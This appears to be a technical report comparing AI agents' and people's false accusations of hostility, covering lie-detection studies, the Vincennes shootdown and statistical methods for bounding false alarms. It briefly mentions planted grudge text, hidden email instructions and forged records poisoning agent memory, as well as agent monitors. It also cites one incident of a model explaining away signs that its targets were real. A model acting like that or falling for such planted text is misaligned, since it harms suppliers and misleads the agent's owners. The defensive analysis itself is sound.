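No published study appears to measure how often copies of one model mistake the same harmless act for a hostile one. Two related studies compare different models. In *True (VIS) Lies* (2026), models judged the intentions behind misleading charts, and their explanations tended to resemble one another more than they resembled people's. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that several models tend to see too little malice, which would lead them to miss hostile acts more than to raise false alarms. A shared tendency doesn't show that models err on the same cases, since two copies could each raise false alarms about 2% of harmless notices and still accuse different suppliers.

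## How AI error rates compare with human misperception

The most direct way to compare people with AI models is to have both judge the same act, but few studies of suspicion do this. One that does is *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, by Wu and Shi (2026), which compared models' answers with human answers that Brotzeller and colleagues had collected earlier.

### Why a whistleblower acted

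Brotzeller and colleagues had 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the story's four versions, he keeps quiet or reports it inside the company, to the regulator or to a newspaper. The participants wrote why they thought he had acted that way. Wu and Shi gave the same story to Google's Gemma 4 12B and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted all the answers by motive, with no indication of which ones people had written. The ranges in the table cover the four versions.

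| Who explained the act | Answers that mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5% to 16.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, after an added sentence about moving an armchair | 0% to 7% |
| Gemma 4 12B, after an added sentence that gave Stephan a grudge | 55% to 93% |

The gap between people and the model may be smaller than it looks. Each version had only about 50 human readers, so 8.5% is about four people. Readers could also list several reasons, while Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each of the model's completions.

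Larger models showed the same tendency with a second story, in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. People and models rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. When the doctor reported the fraud, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated his wish to harm the colleague lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, and his wish to help others higher, by 0.59 to 1.59 points. When the doctor kept quiet, however, Gemma rated his sense of duty and his concern about others lower than people did.

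To test whether Gemma's low malice ratings understated its suspicion of the doctor, Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to recognise each motive in the model's internal activity, using short texts that stated the motive outright. Just before Gemma rated the doctor, the classifiers also found little sign of malice as a motive, so they detected no stronger suspicion behind the low ratings. Gemma's ratings for duty and concern, however, went beyond what the classifiers found.

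This shows that the models start from a charitable assumption, but not that they judge motives accurately. Stephan and the doctor are fictional, so nobody can say what they wanted. People may have seen too much malice in these stories, or the models may have seen too little.

The grudge sentence also shows how easily the assumption is overturned. With it added, Gemma mentioned the wish to harm in most cases, even though somebody with a grudge may still report fraud because fraud is wrong. Wu and Shi did not show the sentence to people, who might have reacted just as strongly. A line in Agent A's files about an old quarrel with Agent B could be enough to make Agent A see a late delivery as revenge, and a competitor could plant that line.

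### Telling liars from honest people

In lie-detection experiments, the researchers know who lied, so they can check each judgment. People do badly in these experiments. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that people were right 50% to 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They judged 59% to 64% of messages truthful. Psychologists call this tendency to believe messages truth bias. The language models of the time showed a much stronger bias, judging 67% to 99% of messages truthful.

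But the same model can judge most people truthful in one setting and most people to be lying in another. David Markowitz also led the 12 studies in *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to judge people's statements. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements truthful and was right 57.5% of the time. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying.

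In one of the 12 studies described in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It therefore accused 80.5% of honest speakers, almost the same rate as for liars. If 5% of speakers lie, Bayes' rule gives a 5.3% chance that an accused speaker lied, so an accusation is almost no evidence of lying. The studies also included interviews in which people can be more than 70% accurate. The model scored below chance on these, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic, presumably because most interviewees were honest and it accused them anyway.

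The model was especially suspicious of people who denied doing something wrong. That bias is a problem here because an innocent party can only deny the accusation. If A asks B whether it sold the bearings to someone else, B will say no whether it is innocent or lying.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which does not.

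| What the prompt told the model | o3: genuine reviews judged false | o3: fake reviews caught | Haiku: genuine reviews judged false | Haiku: fake reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State whether the writer was lying or telling the truth | 25% | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| The text might be deceptive or truthful | 26% | 75% | 26% | 43% |
| Half of the texts are deceptive | 26% | 60% | 39% | 50% |

Haiku's false-alarm rate rose almost fivefold between the first prompt and the last, although the reviews were the same. A firm that warns its purchasing agent about dishonest suppliers could cause a similar change without noticing. o3's false-alarm rate hardly changed, even though the model caught many more fakes under the second prompt.

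On average, the three main reasoning models judged 59.33% of the reviews truthful, while the three models without reasoning judged 71.00% truthful. Barkett and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with reducing truth bias, but one of their three pairs showed the opposite pattern. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, judged 78.67% of the reviews truthful, compared with 55.33% for V3, its model without reasoning. They also write that the reasoning models remain more trusting than people, yet 59.33% is at the bottom of the human range that Markowitz and Hancock reported. The two experiments used different mixtures of texts, so these figures may not be comparable. No published study appears to have repeated these tests with the leading models of 2026.

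Classifiers trained to detect lies do better than people. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 3,653 such models with an average accuracy of 74.4%. They may lose that advantage when a liar has help from a language model. In the paper's own experiment, people and Llama 3.3 rewrote lies that a trained classifier had confidently classified as lies, with up to ten attempts each and the classifier's verdict after every attempt. Llama got the classifier to label 90.6% of the lies as true, compared with 52.7% for people.

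Even with a perfect lie detector, A could answer only part of its question. B could truthfully say it had sold the bearings, or it could give a false reason for an innocent delay because its warehouse had misinformed it.

### How readily people see hostility

Psychologists have spent decades studying hostile attribution bias, people's tendency to take an ambiguous harmful act as deliberate. Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, followed 1,299 children from 12 communities in nine countries. In the third year of the study, when most were about ten, the children imagined ten incidents, such as another child bumping them from behind so that they landed in a puddle in new shoes. For each incident, they said whether the other child had done it by accident or on purpose, and chose what they would do next.

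The children saw hostile intent in 38.5% of the incidents. When they did, they expected to respond aggressively 19.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% when they thought the incident was an accident. This pattern held in all 12 communities. About three quarters of all the aggressive responses followed a judgement of hostile intent. But even children who were sure that the push was deliberate usually planned a milder response, such as ignoring it or cleaning up. An automatic contract that seizes a deposit does so every time an act is classed as hostile.

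The stories left the other child's intention open, so the figure of 38.5% is not a false-alarm rate. The figure also depends on how researchers ask. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, children first explained in their own words why the harm had happened, and chose between two explanations only if their answer was unclear. They gave a hostile explanation in 15% of cases. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* asked Brazilian four-year-olds whether the character was mean, and just over two thirds attributed hostility. The researchers suspect that their closed question raised the number, but the children's young age may also have contributed.

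These results can be compared with Wu and Shi's free-text answers, since both concern an act whose motive the story leaves open. The comparison is limited because the children imagined being the victim, whose shoes get wet, while the people reading about Stephan were bystanders. Stephan had also done something that many people would admire.

A closer test already exists for adults. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 15 short stories, five clearly deliberate, five ambiguous and five accidental. Respondents explain each act and say how they would react. Their answers to the accidental stories could give something close to a false-alarm rate, and their answers to the deliberate ones a miss rate. The study used language models only to score people's answers, and the models scored them much as trained raters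 would. Having models answer the questions themselves would allow their error rates to be compared with people's on the same scale.

### People who know that mistakes happen

In laboratory games, people face real losses and can retaliate against a real partner. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In most of the games, each intended move had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed by a computer. Players knew this rate and were told when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one.

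People were much more patient when errors were possible. In the games where cooperation could be profitable, they still cooperated 63% to 77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, they did so 13% to 42% of the time. Many waited for two or three defections before punishing, and the successful strategies overlooked the first. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records one successful replication.

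Patient players did not necessarily perceive intent accurately. Under the rule from Mahadew and Shock's model, at an error rate of one in eight, a single defection is more likely to be an accident only if the partner had at least an 87.5% chance of meaning to cooperate. Players in these games cooperated 49% to 61% of the time overall, so the patient ones probably forgave many deliberate defections as well. They still did well because restoring cooperation was worth more than catching every deliberate defection.

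Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested retaliated every time a partner had just exploited them. Their prompts didn't mention accidents, so the fair comparison is with people in the experiment's games without errors, who retaliated 58% to 87% of the time after a first defection. The models were harsher than those people, but the difference is much smaller than the one between the models and the patient players.

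A follow-up experiment, *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), kept the same error rate but showed players what their partner had intended as well as what happened. Cooperation rose to the level of games without errors, and more than two thirds of players used strategies that ignored the outcome and responded only to the intention. Accidents therefore seem to damage human cooperation mostly because people don't know what the other side meant.

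Some people punished accidents that they knew were accidents. When the rewards for cooperating were low, about 15% of players treated a partner as cooperative only if it had both meant to cooperate and succeeded. A count of wrongful retaliation would include these players, although they had not misperceived anything. Similarly, an AI agent that cancels another agent's contract after a lorry breakdown may have understood that the breakdown was an accident but have instructions that make no allowance for accidents.

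### Two military alarms

Unlike players in a laboratory, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes feared for their lives when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, mistaking the airliner for an attacking fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's recordings. The comparison shows where the mistakes arose.

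The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was not sending it. The operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the plane, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. This resembles A's mistake of filing another supplier's notice under B.

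From then on, the crew believed they were tracking an F-14. The plane did not answer their radio warnings. As it approached, the sailor who relayed tactical information repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, though his own display would have shown it climbing. Three others supported his report, though perhaps not independently. The senior air-defence officer passed it to the captain without looking at the display in front of him, and later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

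A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the sailor's error might be "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced that an attack is under way rejects information that doesn't fit. Fatigue and the stress of combat made this more likely. The captain also had only 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the investigation, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

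The recordings contradict the reports of a descent, but it is less certain how much the false report mattered. The general in charge of US forces in the region thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because a climbing plane could still have attacked and the other warning signs would have remained. Both were judging their own side's conduct, and the chairman put the main blame on Iran.

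Five years earlier, in September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites wrongly indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had reasoned partly that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

The crew of the Vincennes misreported correct radar data, and in 1983 an officer overruled a false satellite warning. Together, these cases don't support a general rule that either the human or the machine should have the last word. We also can't calculate an error rate from them, because that would require counting all the harmless aircraft that crews left alone and all the satellite warnings that officers dismissed, and those events get little publicity.

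The cases can be compared with incident reports about AI agents. Claude Mythos 5, for example, explained away signs that its targets were real. The sailor on the Vincennes seems to have made the same kind of error in the opposite direction, explaining away signs that his target was harmless.

### Why there is no single ratio

The available figures can't be used to compare how often AI agents and people raise false alarms, because each figure measures something different.

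| What researchers counted | Rate | Counted among | Was the truth known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who saw hostile intent | 38.5% | Imaginary ambiguous incidents | No, the stories left it open |
| People who mentioned a wish to harm | 8.5% to 16.3% | Explanations of a fictional report or silence | No |
| Players who retaliated after a first defection, with errors possible | 23% to 37% | First defections, whether deliberate or accidental | Yes, but the rate combines both kinds |
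| o3 judging genuine reviews false | 25% to 26% | Genuine hotel reviews | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash judging truthful people to be lying | 80.5% | Truthful statements in one study | Yes |
| Detectors flagging harmless tool outputs | 0% to over 90% | Tool outputs without an attack | Yes |

Only the last three rows are false-alarm rates, so dividing a figure from the first three rows by one of them would be meaningless. Even the last three are hard to compare with each other, because a hotel review, a spoken denial and a database entry are difficult in different ways. The table also has no human results for the same items.

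Accuracy on balanced tests is also a poor guide to how reliable accusations would be when deception is rare. Under its best prompt, o3 classified 74.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with near 50% for a person, but half of those reviews were fake. If only 1% of the messages an agent reads were deceptive, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make just 2.8% of its accusations correct, compared with 1% for a person guessing at random. Neither would be accurate enough to justify punishment, despite the large difference in test scores.

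The number of judgements matters as much as the error rate. In a hypothetical example, a purchasing clerk judges 20 harmless acts a day and wrongly finds hostility in 5% of them, which is one error a day. An AI agent judges 10,000 harmless acts a day and is wrong about only 0.1%, but that is ten errors a day.

| | One clerk | One AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless acts judged each day | 20 | 10,000 |
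| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| False alarms each day | 1 | 10 |
| Share of false alarms that lead to retaliation | 20% | 100% |
| Wrongful retaliations each day | 0.2 | 10 |

The agent's false-alarm rate per judgement is one-fiftieth of the clerk's, but it still raises ten times as many false alarms in total. Suppose the clerk retaliates after one suspicion in five, roughly the rate the children expected of themselves, and the agent retaliates every time. The agent then causes fifty times as many wrongful retaliations. It would need a false-alarm rate of 0.002% to cause no more of them than the clerk.

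Whether this comparison is right depends on what would have happened without the agent. If 500 clerks had previously judged those 10,000 acts, they would have raised 500 false alarms a day and retaliated wrongly 100 times, so the agent would be a large improvement. If nobody had judged most of the acts, because checking every tracking entry for signs of bad faith wasn't worth a clerk's time, then most of the ten wrongful retaliations are new. The second case is likely because agents make it practical to check many more acts. A firm that once looked into a delay only when the production line stopped can now have an agent examine every notice from every supplier.

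### What makes each of them go wrong

An average rate also doesn't show when errors happen. People's worst errors tend to come from their own state and history. The crew of the Vincennes had been warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and they were tired and already under fire. Grievance also contributes. Dodge and colleagues found that children who behaved more aggressively in one year were more likely to see hostile intent in the next, and that those who saw hostile intent later reported being more aggressive, even after allowing for their earlier behaviour. Mahadew and Shock's simulated agents fell into a similar spiral, but they learned from one another's moves, whereas a child can arrive at a new playground already suspicious.

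A language model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or fear for its life, but text can still give it a grievance, as one sentence did with Gemma. Its other weaknesses have little to do with how a person would feel about the case. A hidden instruction in an email, an unfamiliar arrangement of field names or a news report from after its training can lead it to make a confident accusation that a human clerk wouldn't understand. Other copies of the model may make the same accusation.

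A test in calm conditions probably underestimates the error rates of both people and models. It leaves out the crises that distort people's judgment, and it may leave out the forged notices or new carriers that mislead models. A clerk would probably judge B least accurately just after a bitter argument about prices. Agent A might judge B accurately that week, then misjudge it on an ordinary Monday when the tracking company changes its format.

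Because their errors have different causes, a person and an AI agent might catch some of each other's mistakes, as Petrov caught the satellites' false alarm. This works only if the person looks at the evidence. The officer on the Vincennes had a correct display in front of him but relied on a colleague's description of it. A manager who approves A's decision after reading A's own summary of the delivery record is also relying on a description instead of the evidence.

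## How error rates could be estimated and bounded

Suppose Agent A's owner will let it punish suppliers only if it wrongly accuses them in at most 0.1% of harmless cases, which is close to the limit the earlier decision rule gave in one example. The owner needs a way to check whether A meets this limit.

### About 3,000 clean trials

The simplest way to estimate A's false-alarm rate is to show it many harmless acts and count its accusations. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. At a rate of 0.1%, that probability falls to 5% after 2,995 trials, so an agent that accuses nobody in that many trials is unlikely to have a rate above 0.1%. In general, n trials without a false alarm give a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n.

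A good agent can still fail this test. If A's true rate were 0.05%, half the target, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a false alarm. With one false alarm, the owner would need about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same bound. Confirming the rate of 1 in 100,000 required earlier for the irrevocable trigger would take about 300,000 trials without a false alarm.

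The bound also assumes that the owner runs the test once. Suppose A's true rate is 0.1%, and after each failed test its developer makes a change that doesn't help and tries again. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep testing and fixing without this problem. The method bounds the chance that the next trial will reveal a kind of failure the developer has not seen before. The bound holds however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. A developer who had fixed A's misreading of "HOLD" codes could use it to judge whether other misreadings were still likely to turn up. But the bound does not cover kinds of failure already seen, so it limits the total false-alarm rate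 only if the fixes work.

Finding suitable trials may be harder than running enough of them. The trials have to come from the conditions in which A will work, and 3,000 notices from one carrier are little evidence of how A will handle another carrier's format. The owner also has to know that each act was harmless. The owner can be sure of this with staged deliveries, but they may not resemble real ones, and nobody may ever learn why some real shipments were late. Li and colleagues partly address both problems by adjusting for a known difference between test tasks and real ones and by using a cheap automatic judge in place of some human checks.

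### Waiting for more evidence

A doesn't have to decide after one late delivery. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, A keeps a running ratio. It divides the probability of the observed deliveries if B is hostile by their probability if B is cooperative. A accuses B if the ratio gets high enough, clears B if it gets low enough, and otherwise waits for another delivery. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald's thresholds are

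(1 − β)/α to accuse, and β/(1 − α) to clear

If agent A is set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 5%, it accuses agent B once the evidence is 950 times as likely under hostility as under accident. It clears B once that ratio falls to about 0.05.

If accidents again reverse 10% of all moves, each defection multiplies the ratio by 9 and each on-time shipment divides it by 9. Three more defections than on-time shipments give a ratio of 729, and four more give 6,561. A therefore accuses B only after seeing four more defections than on-time shipments, and clears B after seeing two more on-time shipments than defections.

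The drawback is that A absorbs at least four harms before it acts. If it keeps shipping in the meantime, it loses 3 points each time, or at least 12 in total. A could bear that loss in a long relationship, but not if a single default could ruin it.

Wald's thresholds are approximate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that only a threshold of 1/α, here 1,000, guarantees the false-alarm rate. Wald's threshold and this one lead to the same decision in this example because the ratio jumps from 729 to 6,561. The jump also makes the test stricter than A's owner asked for, with a 0.015% chance of wrongly accusing an honest partner in each test. Accusing at three extra defections would raise that chance to 0.14%, just over the 0.1% target.

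*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes how auditors can also use the 1/α threshold. An auditor can choose each test based on earlier results and stop at any time, and the probability of wrongly rejecting a sound model is still at most α.

These guarantees depend on the accident rate. If a port strike raises it from 10% to 40% and A still uses 10% in its calculation, an honest partner's chance of being wrongly accused rises from 0.015% to 12%. The agent that Mahadew and Shock built has a similar weakness. It forgives two defections in five rounds, so it condemns about 0.1% of cooperative partners at 5% noise, but 0.9% at 10%.

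If A starts a new test each time it clears B, the small risks of misjudging an honest B add up to 14% over 1,000 tests. If A never clears B and keeps one running total, an honest B has only a 0.015% chance of ever being four defections ahead. But after fifty honest weeks, on-time shipments will typically outnumber defections by about forty. If B then started to cheat, A wouldn't notice until B's new defections outnumbered its new on-time shipments by about 44.

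### Partners that cheat only occasionally

The test above looks for a partner that always means to defect. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) introduces tests that can find smaller departures from expected behaviour. One checks whether a player could have earned more by choosing differently. This test would not suit A. B could earn more in any single week by selling the bearings elsewhere, so the test would eventually flag honest shipping as a deviation.

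Another of their tests compares a player's moves with an agreed policy. In two simulated games, the time it took to detect a deviation grew with the inverse square of its size, so a deviation half as large took four times as long to detect. A can apply the same approach to B's deliveries. Suppose 10% of shipments fail when B is honest, and A uses a threshold of 1,000. Even if A knew which higher failure rate to look for, it would need about five weeks on average to detect a partner whose shipments failed 90% of the time, 14 to 17 weeks at 50%, and about three years at 20%.

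Such a test shows that B's shipments fail more often than agreed, but not why. A supplier with an unreliable lorry would give the same result as one that occasionally sold the bearings elsewhere.

### Setting the alarm threshold from harmless examples

With conformal prediction, A can set an alarm threshold without knowing the accident rate. It uses any model, even a poor one, to give suspicion scores to n acts that it knows to be harmless, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that, for a false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A raises an alarm only if the same model gives a new act a higher score.

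For a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, A needs at least 999 harmless examples. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest of their scores. If a new harmless act comes from the same source as the examples, each of the 1,000 acts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one sets off an alarm at most once in 1,000 times. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the acts carries no information.

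The 0.1% is an average over all the sets of 999 examples that A might have collected. There is a 37% chance that A's own set produces a threshold so low that the false-alarm rate exceeds 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate doesn't exceed 0.1%, A needs 2,995 examples, the same number as in the test with clean trials.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this stricter version to monitor language-model agents. Another model scores each step of an agent's work, and the monitor stops runs that seem likely to fail. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives and caught more failing runs.

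Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold using the highest value that each successful run reached at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole run. If A instead set a separate 0.1% threshold for each of ten documents about a delivery, its false-alarm rate for the delivery could reach 1%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that calibrating each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole sequence.

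*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a related method that limits how often maintenance agents hold back when nothing is wrong. A weak model makes the system miss more problems but doesn't raise the expected rate of false alarms above the limit, so the owner still has to check for misses separately. The owner also can't read the error rate from A's log. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that an operator can observe how often an agent escalates a case, but needs the true answers to know how often it was wrong.

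### When the examples go out of date

A threshold may stop being valid when the model changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets. Changing a model's numerical precision or the randomness of its answers after calibration was enough to break the guarantee. Retraining can also move the threshold. When Shire and Kim trained one detector design five times, the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A's owner would therefore have to recalibrate after every update.

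Changes in the world cause the same problem. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to monitor robots, notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a new operator can void the strict guarantee. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a robot monitor calibrated on familiar tasks seemed to transfer well to new ones, but the guarantee was only approximate for the new tasks.

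If A knows how the mix of notices has changed, it can give more weight to examples of the kinds that are now more common. This works when only the mix has changed, for example when more notices come from a familiar carrier, but not when "stock reallocated" now means something different.

When conditions change slowly in unknown ways, A can give more weight to recent examples. *A Gentle Introduction* suggests, as one option, counting each example 1% less than the one after it. But even an endless history would then count for only as much as 99 fresh examples, and a 0.1% target needs 999. No threshold would be high enough to meet the target, so A could never raise an alarm. If A discounted old examples ten times more slowly, it could meet the target, but it would take longer to adapt.

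The same guide gives a worst-case bound for such changes:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 2 × (the weighted average of the shifts)

Each example's shift ranges from 0, if conditions have not changed since then, to 1, if conditions then had nothing in common with today's. Even if every shift is only 0.01, the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the guarantee no longer shows that A meets its target.

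The false alarm rate can also be low on average but high for one group. If one carrier sends 0.1% of all notices, A could raise a false alarm about every notice from that carrier and still meet the overall target. A could calibrate each carrier separately, but it would then need at least 999 harmless examples from each.

### Verdicts that small changes cannot overturn

Conformal prediction gives no protection against someone who designs an input to look suspicious. Randomized smoothing does, within limits. A makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, judges them all and adopts the most common verdict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change such a verdict can withstand. This limit is the certified radius:

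r = (σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common verdict, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the next most common one. Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose a scale at A's loading dock reports a crate's weight, and A adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 kg. If at least 99% of the noisy readings lead to the verdict "full" and at most 1% to "partly empty", the radius is about 4.65 kg. An attacker can't change the verdict by shifting the reading 4 kg, but can by changing it from 500 kg to zero.

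The certified changes to pictures are small too. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against changes smaller than shifting one colour value in one pixel by half its range. A pattern printed on a crate could easily change a picture by more than that.

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents that exchange numbers and try to agree on one. Each agent questions its neighbours repeatedly, with slight variations, and averages the answers after dropping the most extreme. In simulations, this kept false values from spreading. It should work well against a hallucination that appears in one answer and not the next, but less well against a forger who gives the same false number every time.

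Text is harder to smooth because words have no natural distance between them. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with synonyms, which could protect A from an attacker who only swaps "late" for "overdue", but not from one who adds a sentence accusing B of theft.

Another approach limits how many records an attacker can plant, but not what they contain. *SMSR* (2026) adapts it to agents with long-term memories. Suppose A has 100 records about B and judges B many times, each time using five records chosen at random. If 90% of the verdicts are "harmless", an attacker must change more than 40% of all verdicts to win a majority. Nine forged records would appear in only 38% of the draws, so they can't overturn the majority verdict, but ten would appear in 42% and might. The drawback is that A never sees more than five records at once, so it could overlook a pattern that spans many records, such as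 B being punctual many Mondays in a row.

### Which sources of error each method covers

| Method | Inputs built to deceive | Hallucinated or misparsed observations | Changed conditions | Errors shared by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trials | Not covered, because attackers don't choose inputs at random | Covered, if the trials contain the same kinds of fault | Not covered until the owner repeats the trials | The bound holds for each act, but many copies may fail at once |
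| Sequential test | One forger could supply all four defections | Covered, if misreadings are independent and A knows their rate | A wrong accident rate makes the ratio misleading | Another copy's reading of the same record adds little evidence |
| Conformal prediction | Forgeries break exchangeability | Covered on average | Weighting helps with known or slow changes | The average can hide a group that every copy misjudges |
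| Randomized smoothing | Covers small changes, or a limited number of forged records | Filters out random misreadings, but not consistent ones | Not covered, since a stable verdict can still be wrong | All copies may give the same stable but wrong verdict |

Even combined, the methods would miss some cases. Suppose C takes over B's account during a port strike and sends a threat that every copy of A's model classifies as genuine. The threat is too large a change for smoothing to handle, and the other three methods assume conditions that no longer hold. A then needs better evidence, or a response that does less damage if A is wrong.

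### Getting better evidence

Signed messages make it harder to forge a sender's identity. B attaches a code that only its private key can produce, and A uses B's public key to check that the message came from B and that nobody altered it. Checking signatures would have exposed the researcher who impersonated Ash's owner by changing a display name. But anyone who steals B's key can sign messages as B, and valid signatures did little to stop false claims in the experiment with competing software packages.

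B could also sign the log of its decisions, which A might use to check an excuse. A third party should hold a copy so that B cannot rewrite the log later. A dishonest B could still log an order and then cancel it by telephone without logging the cancellation.

Independent sensors can catch errors that a second reading of the same record would repeat. Suppose the carrier's feed and a scale at A's dock each wrongly indicate a missing delivery 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.04% of the time. But if their errors share a cause in 10% of cases, for example because both use the same network, the joint rate is 0.24% under the earlier formula for shared errors. Meeting the 0.1% target would require a shared cause in no more than about 3% of cases. Requiring both to agree also means missing more real defaults. If each independently catches 95% of them, both will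 catch only about 90%.

Readers from different model families are usually less independent than separate sensors because they interpret the same record. In the Hanabi test, mixing models reduced shared errors only slightly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends measuring how much agents' errors depend on each other before combining their answers. A's owner could do this by giving several models the same harmless notices and counting how often they all accuse the sender.

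A can also ask B what happened. Messages helped agents escape feuds in the earlier experiment, but a denial proves little. A should therefore ask for evidence that a cheat would struggle to produce. Suppose 80% of honest suppliers could provide a signed breakdown report from the carrier, but only 5% of cheats could. If A initially thinks there is a 5% chance that B cheated, receiving the report lowers that to 0.3%. If B doesn't provide the report, the chance rises only to 20%, because some honest suppliers couldn't provide one either.

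Waiting is useful when new evidence is likely to arrive, as in the dispute over the $2 fee. Patience also helped people in the noisy prisoner's dilemma. But if A's tracking feed is broken, reading it for another day won't help, and some decisions allow as little time as the captain of the Vincennes had.

### Responses that A can undo

Reversible responses require less proof, which also makes A easier to test. In the earlier example, where wrongful termination carried a 100-point penalty, A's false-alarm rate had to be below 0.03%, which would take more than 10,000 clean trials to confirm. If A instead paused one shipment, and a wrongful pause did no more harm than a miss, the limit would be 0.96%, which would take about 310 clean trials to confirm.

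A can also strengthen its response as evidence accumulates. The table gives an invented scheme for the case with 10% noise. It uses one running total that A never resets, and it assumes that accidents are independent and that an honest B keeps trying to ship.

| Defections minus on-time shipments | A's response | Chance that an honest partner ever faces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask B and the carrier for an explanation | 11% |
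| 2 | Ask for payment before shipping castings | 1.2% |
| 3 | Withhold one shipment | 0.14% |
| 4 | Suspend the contract until a person has checked the original records | 0.015% |

Honest partners often face the mildest step, which only requires them to give an explanation. If a carrier fault made four shipments look late, an innocent B could still reach the last step, but it could then send its proof of shipment and resume trading.

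The response also has to be reversible in practice. If a supplier goes bankrupt during a suspension, an apology doesn't undo the harm. If a hundred buyers suspend B on the same morning because their agents share a model, the combined damage may be permanent even though each buyer can reverse its own suspension.

### Whether tolerance invites attacks

The main objection to these safeguards is that attackers can exploit them. If B knows that A acts only when defections outnumber on-time shipments by four, B can cheat three times and then alternate between shipping and cheating. A never accuses B unless an accident raises that margin to four. During the alternating weeks, B averages 4 points and A only 1.5, compared with 3 each under honest trade. B can also disguise its cheating as accidents by selling the stock elsewhere in an extra 10% of weeks and blaming the lorry. On the earlier figures,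 A would need about three years to notice.

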